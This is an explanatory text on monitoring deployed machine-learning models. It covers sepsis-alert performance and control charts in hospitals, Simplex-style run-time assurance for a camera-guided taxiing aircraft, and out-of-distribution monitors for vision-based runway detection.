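In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that Epic disputed the findings, called the study's configuration hypothetical, and said that hospitals need to tune the model before use. The company argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward staff should use a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In a separate statement, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated use of the system with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients.

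Epic's argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases than the 67% already missed. Epic's argument about the definition is stronger, since experts disagree on how to define sepsis. Singh said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong and that his team thought billing codes were a poor definition.

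Later work cast doubt on using a single accuracy figure for the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version that covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. Performance varied between hospitals. Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaces the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

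Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's was 0.65 to 0.84. When they excluded predictions made after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it does give some warning. Precision was low, at 13% to 26%. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

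### Spring 2020

Michigan had already paused its alerts once, in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that nurses had complained of too many alerts as COVID-19 patients filled the wards. Conventional software health checks would not have detected this problem.

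The alert counts support the nurses' account. Across 24 hospitals in four health systems, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, because the same fever would now indicate a different illness. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they offer another explanation for the higher share of alerts. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients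 were sicker on average, and a sound model would flag a larger share of them. The hospital had reason to pause the alerts under either explanation, because its response procedures assumed a bacterial infection and even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward.

### A control chart from manufacturing

A hospital could have used a control chart to detect the change without waiting for complaints. Factories developed these charts to show when a process departs from its normal variation, for example when a machine begins to overfill bottles. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends them for clinical models but warns that factory data are much more uniform than hospital data. One kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses over time:

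S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the model's error in week *t*, measured in standard deviations above its usual level. The allowance *k* is the excess that the chart ignores each week. An alarm goes off when the sum S passes a limit *h*. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good weeks from making S negative and hiding a later fault.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, S tends to fall by half a point a week and stays near zero while the model works normally, because x averages zero. If the error rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a week on average and reaches 4 after about eight weeks. With a rise of two standard deviations, the alarm would take about three weeks. With a rise of half a standard deviation, the weekly gain averages zero and the alarm may take a very long time. A lower h would shorten these delays but cause more false alarms.

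A chart that looks at each week separately would usually take longer than eight weeks. Such a chart might raise an alarm whenever one week's error is more than three standard deviations above its usual average. If errors follow a normal distribution, a lasting rise of one standard deviation would trigger that alarm in 2.3% of weeks, or about once every 44 weeks.

Michigan's validation covered about 56 sepsis cases a week, of which the model missed 67%. If chance alone causes the weekly variation, the standard deviation of the share missed is √(0.67 × 0.33/56), or about six percentage points. The chart would therefore take eight weeks to detect a rise of one standard deviation, from 67% to 73%. During that time, the model would miss about 3.5 more patients a week, or 28 in total. At a hospital with a quarter as many cases, the standard deviation would be twice as large, so the share missed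 would have to rise by twice as much for the chart to detect it in the same time.

These delays assume that the hospital knows by the end of each week which patients had sepsis, but often it doesn't. The 2021 definition relied partly on diagnostic codes, which hospitals usually complete after discharge, and sepsis patients in Kamran and colleagues' data stayed for a median of 11 days. If each week's labels are complete four weeks later, the alarm comes after twelve weeks instead of eight, and the number of additional missed patients rises from 28 to 42. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the wait is at least 30 days, however quickly the hospital completes its records.

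A hospital can shorten the wait by monitoring an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could check how well it predicts survival to day five. The hospital would get results 25 days sooner, but the check would miss a fault that affects only predictions of later deaths.

A hospital can also chart the alerts themselves, which it can count without labels. The published counts from 2020 allow a rough test. In the eight weeks before the week of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. In the next three weeks it was 9.4%, 10.6% and 15.2%. Starting from zero, S rises to 0.3, 3.4 and 17, so the alarm goes off at the end of the third week, shortly before Michigan paused its alerts. If the chart had been running through the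 winter, S would have been slightly above zero and passed the limit a week earlier. These are averages over 24 hospitals, so a single hospital's chart would be noisier. The nurses were about as fast as the chart, and they could also judge whether the flagged patients looked septic.

### When treatment changes the label

Suppose that among 1,000 patients the model flags 100, of whom 80 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those cases. Another 20 patients develop sepsis without being flagged. The hospital's records now show a much worse model:

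| | If nobody acted on the alerts | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 100 flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Sepsis among the 900 not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is the same in both columns. Treatment prompted by the alerts has prevented sepsis in 40 people, each of whom is recorded as a false alarm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls this effect performativity, in which a model that clinicians trust changes the outcomes it predicts. A control chart tracking this error would raise an alarm because treatment had worked. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the model would learn that patients like those 40 are at low risk.

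Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) reproduced the problem with simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Using a published model and its patient data, they simulated clinicians treating some of the flagged patients who had gone untreated. Each treatment had some chance of preventing the outcome. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC dropped significantly, although its predictions had not changed. They warn that a hospital could abandon a useful model because of such a drop.

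Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture of body fluid and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders for a patient who would otherwise never have met the definition, and the prediction then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for the second version. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after its introduction, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because extra diagnoses and prevented cases could cancel out. The hospitals had also been using the first version, so the earlier rate already reflected the effect of alerts.

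### Withheld alerts, causal adjustment and process measures

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random selection of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Suppose the hospital in the example above withholds 10 of the 100 alerts. About eight of those patients develop sepsis, which gives the correct precision of 80%, but treatment would have prevented four of those cases. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. To reduce the error to four points, the hospital would have to withhold 100 alerts and accept about 40 preventable cases. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once they are part of standard care. The harm depends on how much the alerts help patients. Withholding a useless model's alerts would carry little risk, but the hospital would have to know beforehand that the model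 was useless.

Withholding some alerts can also fail if clinicians learn from the alerts they do see and treat the other patients the same way. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested for this with alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The effect of an alert did not weaken significantly as the system ran longer or as clinicians saw more alerts. This is somewhat reassuring, though clinicians may learn something different from an alert about a particular drug than from a sepsis score.

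Causal adjustment leaves every alert in place and estimates what would have happened without it. Ansari and colleagues first estimate the effect of treatment on the outcome, then multiply it by the rate of treatment before and after the model's introduction. The difference between the two products is the model's own effect on the rate of illness, which they call CE(M). If P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, the corrected precision is:

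corrected precision = recorded precision − CE(M)/P(A)

Suppose that the hospital in the example treated 5% of its 1,000 patients before it had the model and 15% afterwards, and that treatment lowered a patient's risk by 0.4 in both periods. CE(M) is then (−0.4 × 0.15) − (−0.4 × 0.05) = −0.04, or 40 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. The recorded precision is 0.4 and P(A) is 0.1, so the corrected precision is 0.4 + 0.04/0.1 = 0.8, which is the true value.

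But if the hospital believes that treatment lowers the risk by only 0.3, the same formula gives 0.7, and a stable model seems to have lost ten points. To estimate the effect of treatment, the hospital has to compare treated and untreated patients who are alike in every way that matters, and it can't check whether its records include all the relevant information. The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in Ansari and colleagues' simulations, but the researchers knew how treatment worked in those simulations. Their method also covers only models that make a single prediction for each patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't yet apply to the Epic model, which updates its score many times a day.

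*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a related approach that builds the adjustment into a CUSUM control chart. The chart compares outcomes among patients with similar characteristics and controls its false alarm rate even as the model or clinicians' use of it changes. It works if similar patients have the same underlying risk whether or not doctors treat them, or if any bias in whom doctors treat stays constant. According to Ansari and colleagues, the chart becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is also when the records are most distorted. The chart can detect a change in performance but can't measure its size.

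The easiest option is to monitor process measures, which describe what the model and staff do, not whether the predictions were right. A hospital can chart the share of patients flagged, the share of alerts that lead to an examination, and the time from alert to antibiotics. These figures are available within hours, and collecting them doesn't require withholding alerts from any patients. They would have shown the surge of 2020, but they would not reveal that a model was flagging the usual number of patients but the wrong ones, at least until staff began to ignore it. Tracking sepsis deaths instead would not isolate the model's accuracy, because deaths can also rise or fall with the season or with changes in treatment. If deaths do not fall, the model may be inaccurate, clinicians may not trust it, or they may have no effective treatment to give.

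### How hospitals monitor models now

Many hospitals do none of this. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of US hospitals as evidence that health systems commonly adopt prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states, without giving a count, that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. It adds that hospitals rarely have funds for monitoring and are even less often required to do it.

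A monitoring plan, where one exists, may consist of periodic review. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical models, includes a sample plan in which the hospital checks calibration and AUROC every quarter. It revalidates the model if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. Fixed limits make it clear when somebody has to act, but with quarterly checks, a fault that begins just after one review can continue for three months. Successful treatment can also trigger revalidation by reducing the number of recorded cases. In the example of 1,000 patients, recorded cases fell from 100 to 60, a 40% drop that is four times the permitted shift.

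Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend that hospitals also collect information that statistics don't provide. A governance committee should hear in advance about new laboratory tests, software updates and billing rules, and clinicians should have an easy way to report predictions that disagree with their judgement. They also suggest running a model silently at first, with its scores hidden from clinicians. This yields labels that the alerts have not influenced, but only until the alerts go live.

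Hospitals may soon have less vendor information to compare with their own. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that a federal rule finalised in 2023 required makers of certified record software to disclose 31 attributes of each predictive tool, including how they built, validated and maintained it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that a new rule, effective December 28, 2026, removes that requirement.

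A hospital that detects a fault can switch the alerts off, as Michigan did, and rely on its staff to recognise sepsis unaided. This fallback is available immediately, but it becomes less attractive as staff get used to the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently for their comparison, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

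## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: a learned component with a trusted backup

A hospital can switch off a faulty alert and rely on its staff for weeks while it looks for the cause, but an aircraft veering towards the edge of a runway must be corrected within seconds, and warning a person may not be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, but the unconscious pilot couldn't act on it.

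In a run-time assurance architecture, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted component and, when necessary, replaces its output with that of a trusted backup, without waiting for a person. In principle, engineers don't have to prove anything about the untrusted component, which makes the method attractive for neural networks. Researchers have tried it on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline.

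### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated programs because a faulty upgrade could stop production. In one anecdote, a plant never adopted a process improvement that had worked in a pilot, partly because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down.

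The standard protection was to run the same software on several computers and let them vote. Voting guards against a broken computer but not against a design error, which every copy shares. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, because the old majority outvotes them, and upgrading a majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

Sha and colleagues instead used controllers that differ from each other but all meet the same safety requirements, an approach they call analytic redundancy. Since the controllers' outputs can legitimately differ, the monitor judges a controller by its effect on the machine.

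In its usual form, Simplex has an advanced controller, a backup and a decision module. The advanced controller normally runs the machine and can be of any complexity. The backup gives up performance for stability and is simple enough to verify. The decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and hands control to the backup before the machine enters a state from which the backup can't recover it.

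In a 1995 demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into the control software. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of a 2001 article by Sha, gives a related example in the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

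### When to switch

The decision module must identify which states the backup can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable because machines have inertia. As Foo puts it, a driver can't prevent a collision by braking just before the car hits the wall.

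For many control systems, engineers can calculate a set of recoverable states with a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the backup is in control, until the system settles at its target. So if the function starts below some value, it stays below that value. The states where this holds form an ellipsoid, and engineers look for the largest one that fits inside the safety constraints. If they lack a precise model of the machine, as they often do for chemical processes, they may have to find the recoverable states by experiment.

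The decision module checks only at intervals, so it also has to allow for what could happen before the next check. The switching condition is therefore:

switch now if the system could reach an unrecoverable state before the next check

Suppose an aircraft may stray at most 10 m from the centreline. It drifts sideways at up to 1.5 m/s, the decision module checks its position every 0.5 s, and the backup needs 3 m to stop the drift. The backup must take over by 10 − 3 = 7 m. Between two checks, the aircraft can drift another 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m, so the decision module has to switch at 7 − 0.75 = 6.25 m. If *y* is the distance from the centreline, *L* the limit, *d* the distance the backup needs, *v* the maximum drift speed and *T* the time between checks, the module switches when:

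y ≥ L − d − vT

Slower checks leave the network a narrower strip of runway:

| Time between checks | Possible drift between checks | Switch at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.15 m | 6.85 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 6.25 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 3 m | 4 m |
| 4 s | 6 m | 1 m |

No switching point is safe with five seconds between checks, because an aircraft on the centreline at one check could be 7.5 m away at the next. Checking less often without moving the switching point is worse than having a narrow strip. If the module checks every two seconds but still switches at 6.25 m, an aircraft at 6.2 m passes one check, reaches 9.2 m by the next and comes to rest 12.2 m from the centreline.

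Any delay in acting on an alarm also uses up distance. Sha and colleagues describe a group of three computers in which one, the leader, controls the machine and the others can vote to remove it. They prove that a faulty leader loses control within two sampling periods of its violation becoming detectable, where the sampling period is the longest used by any of the three. With a sampling period of 0.5 s, this could take 1 s, so the switching point would move from 6.25 m to 5.5 m.

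The rule can be less cautious if the decision module takes the controller's next command into account. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module predicts the next state from the advanced controller's actual command and switches to the backup only if that state is outside the recoverable set. Suppose the aircraft is drifting at 0.5 m/s and the command will keep it at that speed, so it moves 0.25 m by the next check. If the backup slows the drift at a constant rate, the distance it needs is proportional to the square of the speed. At a third of the maximum speed, it needs a ninth of 3 m, or about 0.33 m, and the switching point moves out to 9.4 m. The network has far more room before the backup takes over, but safety now depends on an accurate estimate of the aircraft's speed as well as its position.

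### The certification problem

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that a program implements its requirements and nothing else. They do this partly by measuring how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code could do something unintended. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) points out that this approach fails for a neural network, since no line of its source code corresponds to a requirement. Running all the code also proves little, because much the same multiplications process every image and the network's output depends on its fitted weights.

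ASTM F3269, a standard first issued in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, instead allows for a "complex function", such as a neural network, whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. A monitor observes this function, and a switch can replace the function's output with a backup's, so that the aircraft stays within safe bounds whatever the function does. According to Cofer, the goal was for the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified. Factories have long faced the same problem of making upgrades safely, but an aircraft manufacturer also has to persuade a regulator.

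### Four monitors for one network

Cofer's group at Collins Aerospace built a demonstration of this architecture around Boeing's taxiing system. The network estimates where the centreline is from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Four monitors run alongside it:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements to track the distance from the centreline | Preferred source |
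| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements | If GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Tests whether the image resembles the training data | To resume after a temporary intervention |

A monitor selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then compares the safety limits with the aircraft's current position and the position where it would stop if it braked, and issues a normal, slow or halt command. The group generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs meet them. This was possible because both programs follow explicit rules, regardless of how complicated the network is.

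The backup controls the aircraft's speed, not its steering. Slowing down allows more time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall. It also shortens the stopping distance, which falls to a quarter if the aircraft halves its speed and brakes equally hard. The group included the slow command because an aircraft that stops unnecessarily blocks the runway.

To create faults, the group deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The project's website, Assured Autonomy, describes the test as a "simulated defect". The demonstration shows that the parts work together and that the monitors can catch a badly wrong network, but a network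 with a rare or subtle fault would be a harder test. Cofer gives no figures for misses, needless halts or detection delays.

### Finding the right rules with a simulator

A monitor also needs limits, and nobody knows in advance which limits suit a particular network. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a paper from NASA and Boeing, used statistics to look for suitable limits. For each image, their taxiing network outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A simple controller turns these two numbers into steering commands.

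The program SYSAI ran this system in a flight simulator from many starting positions and headings. After each run, it updated a statistical model of how far the aircraft would stray from the centreline, and it chose new runs near the boundary between success and failure, where another result would be most informative. Almost every run failed when the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centreline. With a limit of 40 feet (about 12 m), around half succeeded, and runs that began to the left of the centreline did much better than those to the right.

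With the same limit of 40 feet, the system performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Early morning images were darker than the training images, and at 3 pm the aircraft's shadow appeared in the picture. A monitor with no access to the aircraft's position could still raise an alarm outside the 9 am to 1 pm window.

R2U2, a runtime verification tool, takes its limits from SYSAI's results and usually checks its rules once or ten times a second. Its rules can include time limits, unlike the state machine for requests and answers, which had no clock. In the taxiing study, the aircraft must never roll backwards or exceed 5 m/s, and it should get close to the end of the runway within four to five minutes. Its heading error may go outside ±10° for up to two seconds. If a rule fails, R2U2 can operate a switch modelled on ASTM F3269. The fallback could be dead reckoning, which estimates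 position from speed and direction, or the aircraft could stop and contact a remote operator.

Rules like these are easy to get slightly wrong. He and colleagues describe one that raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds. With *h* for the heading error, they write it as:

□((|h| > 10°) U[0 s, 9 s] (|h| ≤ 8°))

The square means "always" and U means "until". At every moment, the error must either be at most 8° or stay above 10° until it falls to 8° within nine seconds. As written, the rule is broken immediately by an error of 9°, which is neither above 10° nor at most 8°. A formula closer to the description would require the error to fall to 8° or less within nine seconds whenever it exceeds 10°.

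Even the intended rule may be too slow. At 5 m/s, an aircraft with a 10° heading error moves sideways at about 0.87 m/s, or nearly 9 m in ten seconds, and in the earlier example the backup had to take over by 7 m. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that in a well-designed system a single wrong prediction doesn't lead directly to an accident, but persistent errors raise the risk. This is a good reason to ignore brief lapses, but the designer has to subtract the sideways distance the aircraft covers during the wait from the safety margin.

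SYSAI also simulated dirt on the camera lens as a black square. The dirt made no difference over much of the image, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. The R2U2 monitor therefore gives more weight to obstructions in those areas and ignores ones that quickly disappear. This should prevent many of the false alarms from reacting to every spot of a certain size, though He and colleagues do not report how many remained.

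### When the network is the sensor

Simplex protects against a bad controller only if the decision module has accurate information about the machine's state. Sha and colleagues state this assumption, which is reasonable for a pendulum whose angle an ordinary sensor measures. With TaxiNet, however, the untrusted component produces the position estimate. The steering controller is already simple, and a verified replacement would not help if it received the same wrong estimate.

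Suppose the aircraft is 8 m from the centreline and the network reports 1 m. A decision module that relies on the network does nothing, although the aircraft passed the switching point long ago. Most of the R2U2 rules would not catch the error, because they check the distance and heading error that the network itself outputs, and a steady, plausible but wrong estimate would satisfy them. The measurements of image brightness, contrast and obstruction could expose some causes of a wrong estimate, but they don't give the aircraft's position. He and colleagues note that a more realistic study would add signals such as GPS.

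Kaakai and Raffi's design principles include that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. Cofer's GPS monitor comes closest to meeting this principle. The computer vision monitor uses a different method from the network but also depends on camera images, so glare or a dirty lens could mislead both. A camera error can also reach the GPS monitor, because it adds velocities to a starting position that the computer vision monitor resets from time to time. If a reset is 4 m off, the GPS estimate will be 4 m off until something corrects it.

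The inertial monitor needs no outside signal once it has a starting position. Like any independent sensor, though, it is useful only while its error is small compared with the safety margin, and its error grows quickly. If it overstates sideways acceleration by only 0.01 m/s², its position estimate will be wrong by ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 0.5 m after ten seconds and 4.5 m after thirty. The decision module has to subtract the possible error from the 6.25 m switching point, so after thirty seconds it would have to switch at 1.75 m. After about 35 seconds, the possible error reaches 6.25 m, and the aircraft has to slow or stop even if it appears to be exactly on the centreline.

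*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives conditions on a taxiing network's behaviour that guarantee the safety of the whole system, and proposes using them for run-time monitoring. Designers could use such conditions to determine how large an error the aircraft can tolerate. However, a monitor can check a limit on the difference between the estimated and true positions only if it has another way to measure the true position.

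The original Simplex idea fits better when the network chooses an action and other instruments measure the result. In a later part of Cofer's project, the network's task was to avoid midair collisions. The design took the positions of other aircraft from ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions by radio, and it included a conventional avoidance function as a baseline. A monitor can then calculate the separation between two aircraft without relying on the network. Cofer (2023) describes a formal analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network, which found that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could in principle catch that failure if it switched to the backup while there was still time to turn.

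### When the backup fails

The guarantee also depends on the backup and the decision module. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the programs share an operating system and it crashes, the backup may crash too.

A backup can run perfectly and still fail because the machine's physical behaviour has changed. Suppose the runway is wet and the backup needs 5 m to stop the drift instead of 3 m. The aircraft should then switch to the backup at 4.25 m from the centreline. If the decision module still uses 6.25 m, it may hand over control at 7 m, and the aircraft will drift to 12 m before the backup stops it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address such problems with a backup designed to tolerate some physical failures. They also add a monitor that estimates uncertainty and can trigger the switch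 even while the machine is inside its usual safe region.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can calculate the recoverable set. A set that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small causes needless switches. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add that existing methods for designing backups set no real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course. In the taxiing example, the backup stops the drift within 3 m, but nothing specifies how soon it must return the aircraft to the centreline.

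### Needless switches and switching back

Ordinary measurement noise can trigger the backup while the aircraft is safe. Suppose the position readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the aircraft is rolling steadily 4 m from the centreline. About 1.2% of readings will exceed 6.25 m. At two checks a second, that is about three needless switches every two minutes.

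If the aircraft had to see two high readings in a row before switching, it would still switch needlessly about once every two minutes. Two such errors rarely coincide, but waiting for the second reading allows another 0.75 m of drift, so the switching point has to move in to 5.5 m, where high readings are more common. A more accurate sensor, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, would help more. Under the original rule, it would reduce needless switches to about one every 41 hours.

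After switching to the backup, the system has to decide whether to return control to the network. In the traditional design, as Smolka and Stoller (2019) describe it, the backup stays in control. This is safe but gives up the advanced controller's performance after a single intervention, which may have been a false alarm. If the system returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside 6.25 m, the network may steer it out again. The two controllers could then alternate rapidly, and this can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

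*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) therefore uses a separate condition for switching back. For the taxiing aircraft, that might mean returning control to the learned component only within 3 m of the centreline. Even at the maximum drift speed, the aircraft would then take more than two seconds to reach the switching point again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* adds a dwell time, a minimum period for the system to settle under one controller before switching to the other. The minimum can apply to the average time between switches, which allows an occasional quick switch if the others are far enough apart.

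Neither condition shows whether the network has recovered. If the afternoon sun caused the error, the network will still be wrong after the backup has brought the aircraft back to the centreline. Cofer's design therefore checks the network confidence monitor before resuming normal taxiing. If that monitor is wrong, the aircraft may have to slow or halt again, but it should not leave the runway as long as another monitor tracks its position correctly.

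## Vision-based landing: detecting inputs the network cannot handle

The taxiing aircraft in the previous case could check the network's estimate of its position against GPS. Many vision systems have no second measurement of what the camera sees, so their monitors must use the image, the surrounding conditions or the network's internal calculations. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary safety rules are hard to apply to such systems. A robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with a laser measurement of the nearest obstacle. A car's emergency braking system, however, should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can't distinguish the two, and nobody can specify which pixel values represent a pedestrian.

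A drift test compares whole batches of data, but during a landing each image must be checked on its own. Engineers have therefore turned to anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when an input looks different from normal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft would then compute its own position from the runway's place in the image.

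### Three things to look for

A monitor can look for conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. Dario and colleagues' ODD requires a single, fully visible runway with clear markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away (about 150 m to 5.6 km), on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and no more than 4° to either side. The ODD also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

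A monitor can look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, or for inputs on which this particular network is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the second kind out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the network's scope is the set of inputs where f(x) = Ω(x). Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes.

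Some hypothetical images show how the three targets differ:

| Image | Inside the design domain? | Like the training data? | Runway located correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approach, 5° to the side, with similar approaches in the training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear approach to a runway surrounded by snow, with no snow in the training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary approach, but the network marks a parallel taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |
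| Approach in thick fog, with no fog in the training data | No | No | No |

The sideways approach is a realistic case. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) in LARD, a public dataset of runway images, were inside the domain they had specified.

The boundary between inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that don't is also vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in three steps. Their network classified 94% of the originals correctly, then 80%, 55% and 38% after each successive step. It isn't clear at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every photograph at the first step would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

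Ferreira and colleagues distinguish inputs that are unusual because of noise or bad weather from those that show a familiar object with unfamiliar attributes, such as a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training images were taken in summer. A third kind of unusual input shows an object that belongs to none of the network's categories, such as a dog on the road. The network can't classify the dog correctly, so the fallback shouldn't depend on getting a better answer from the network.

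The three targets also require different information. A monitor can check the flight conditions with other sensors before the network runs, and it can compare the image with the training images without using the network. It can detect the network's own errors only by examining what the network computed. Dario and colleagues want to reserve the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that observe only the input, because an odd internal value may come from an odd image or from a flaw in the network. Most researchers use the term more loosely, and many published "OOD detectors" rely on the network's internal values.

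### Confidence, distance and recorded activations

The simplest detector uses the network's confidence. A classifier computes a number *z* for each class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

The detector rejects the image if the largest share, the maximum softmax probability, is below a threshold. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a largest share of 0.98, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.55, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject only the second image. This check takes almost no extra computation. But the shares must add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained on, even if the object belongs to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given an image of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates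 cats from dogs, the classifier may classify it as a cat with high confidence.

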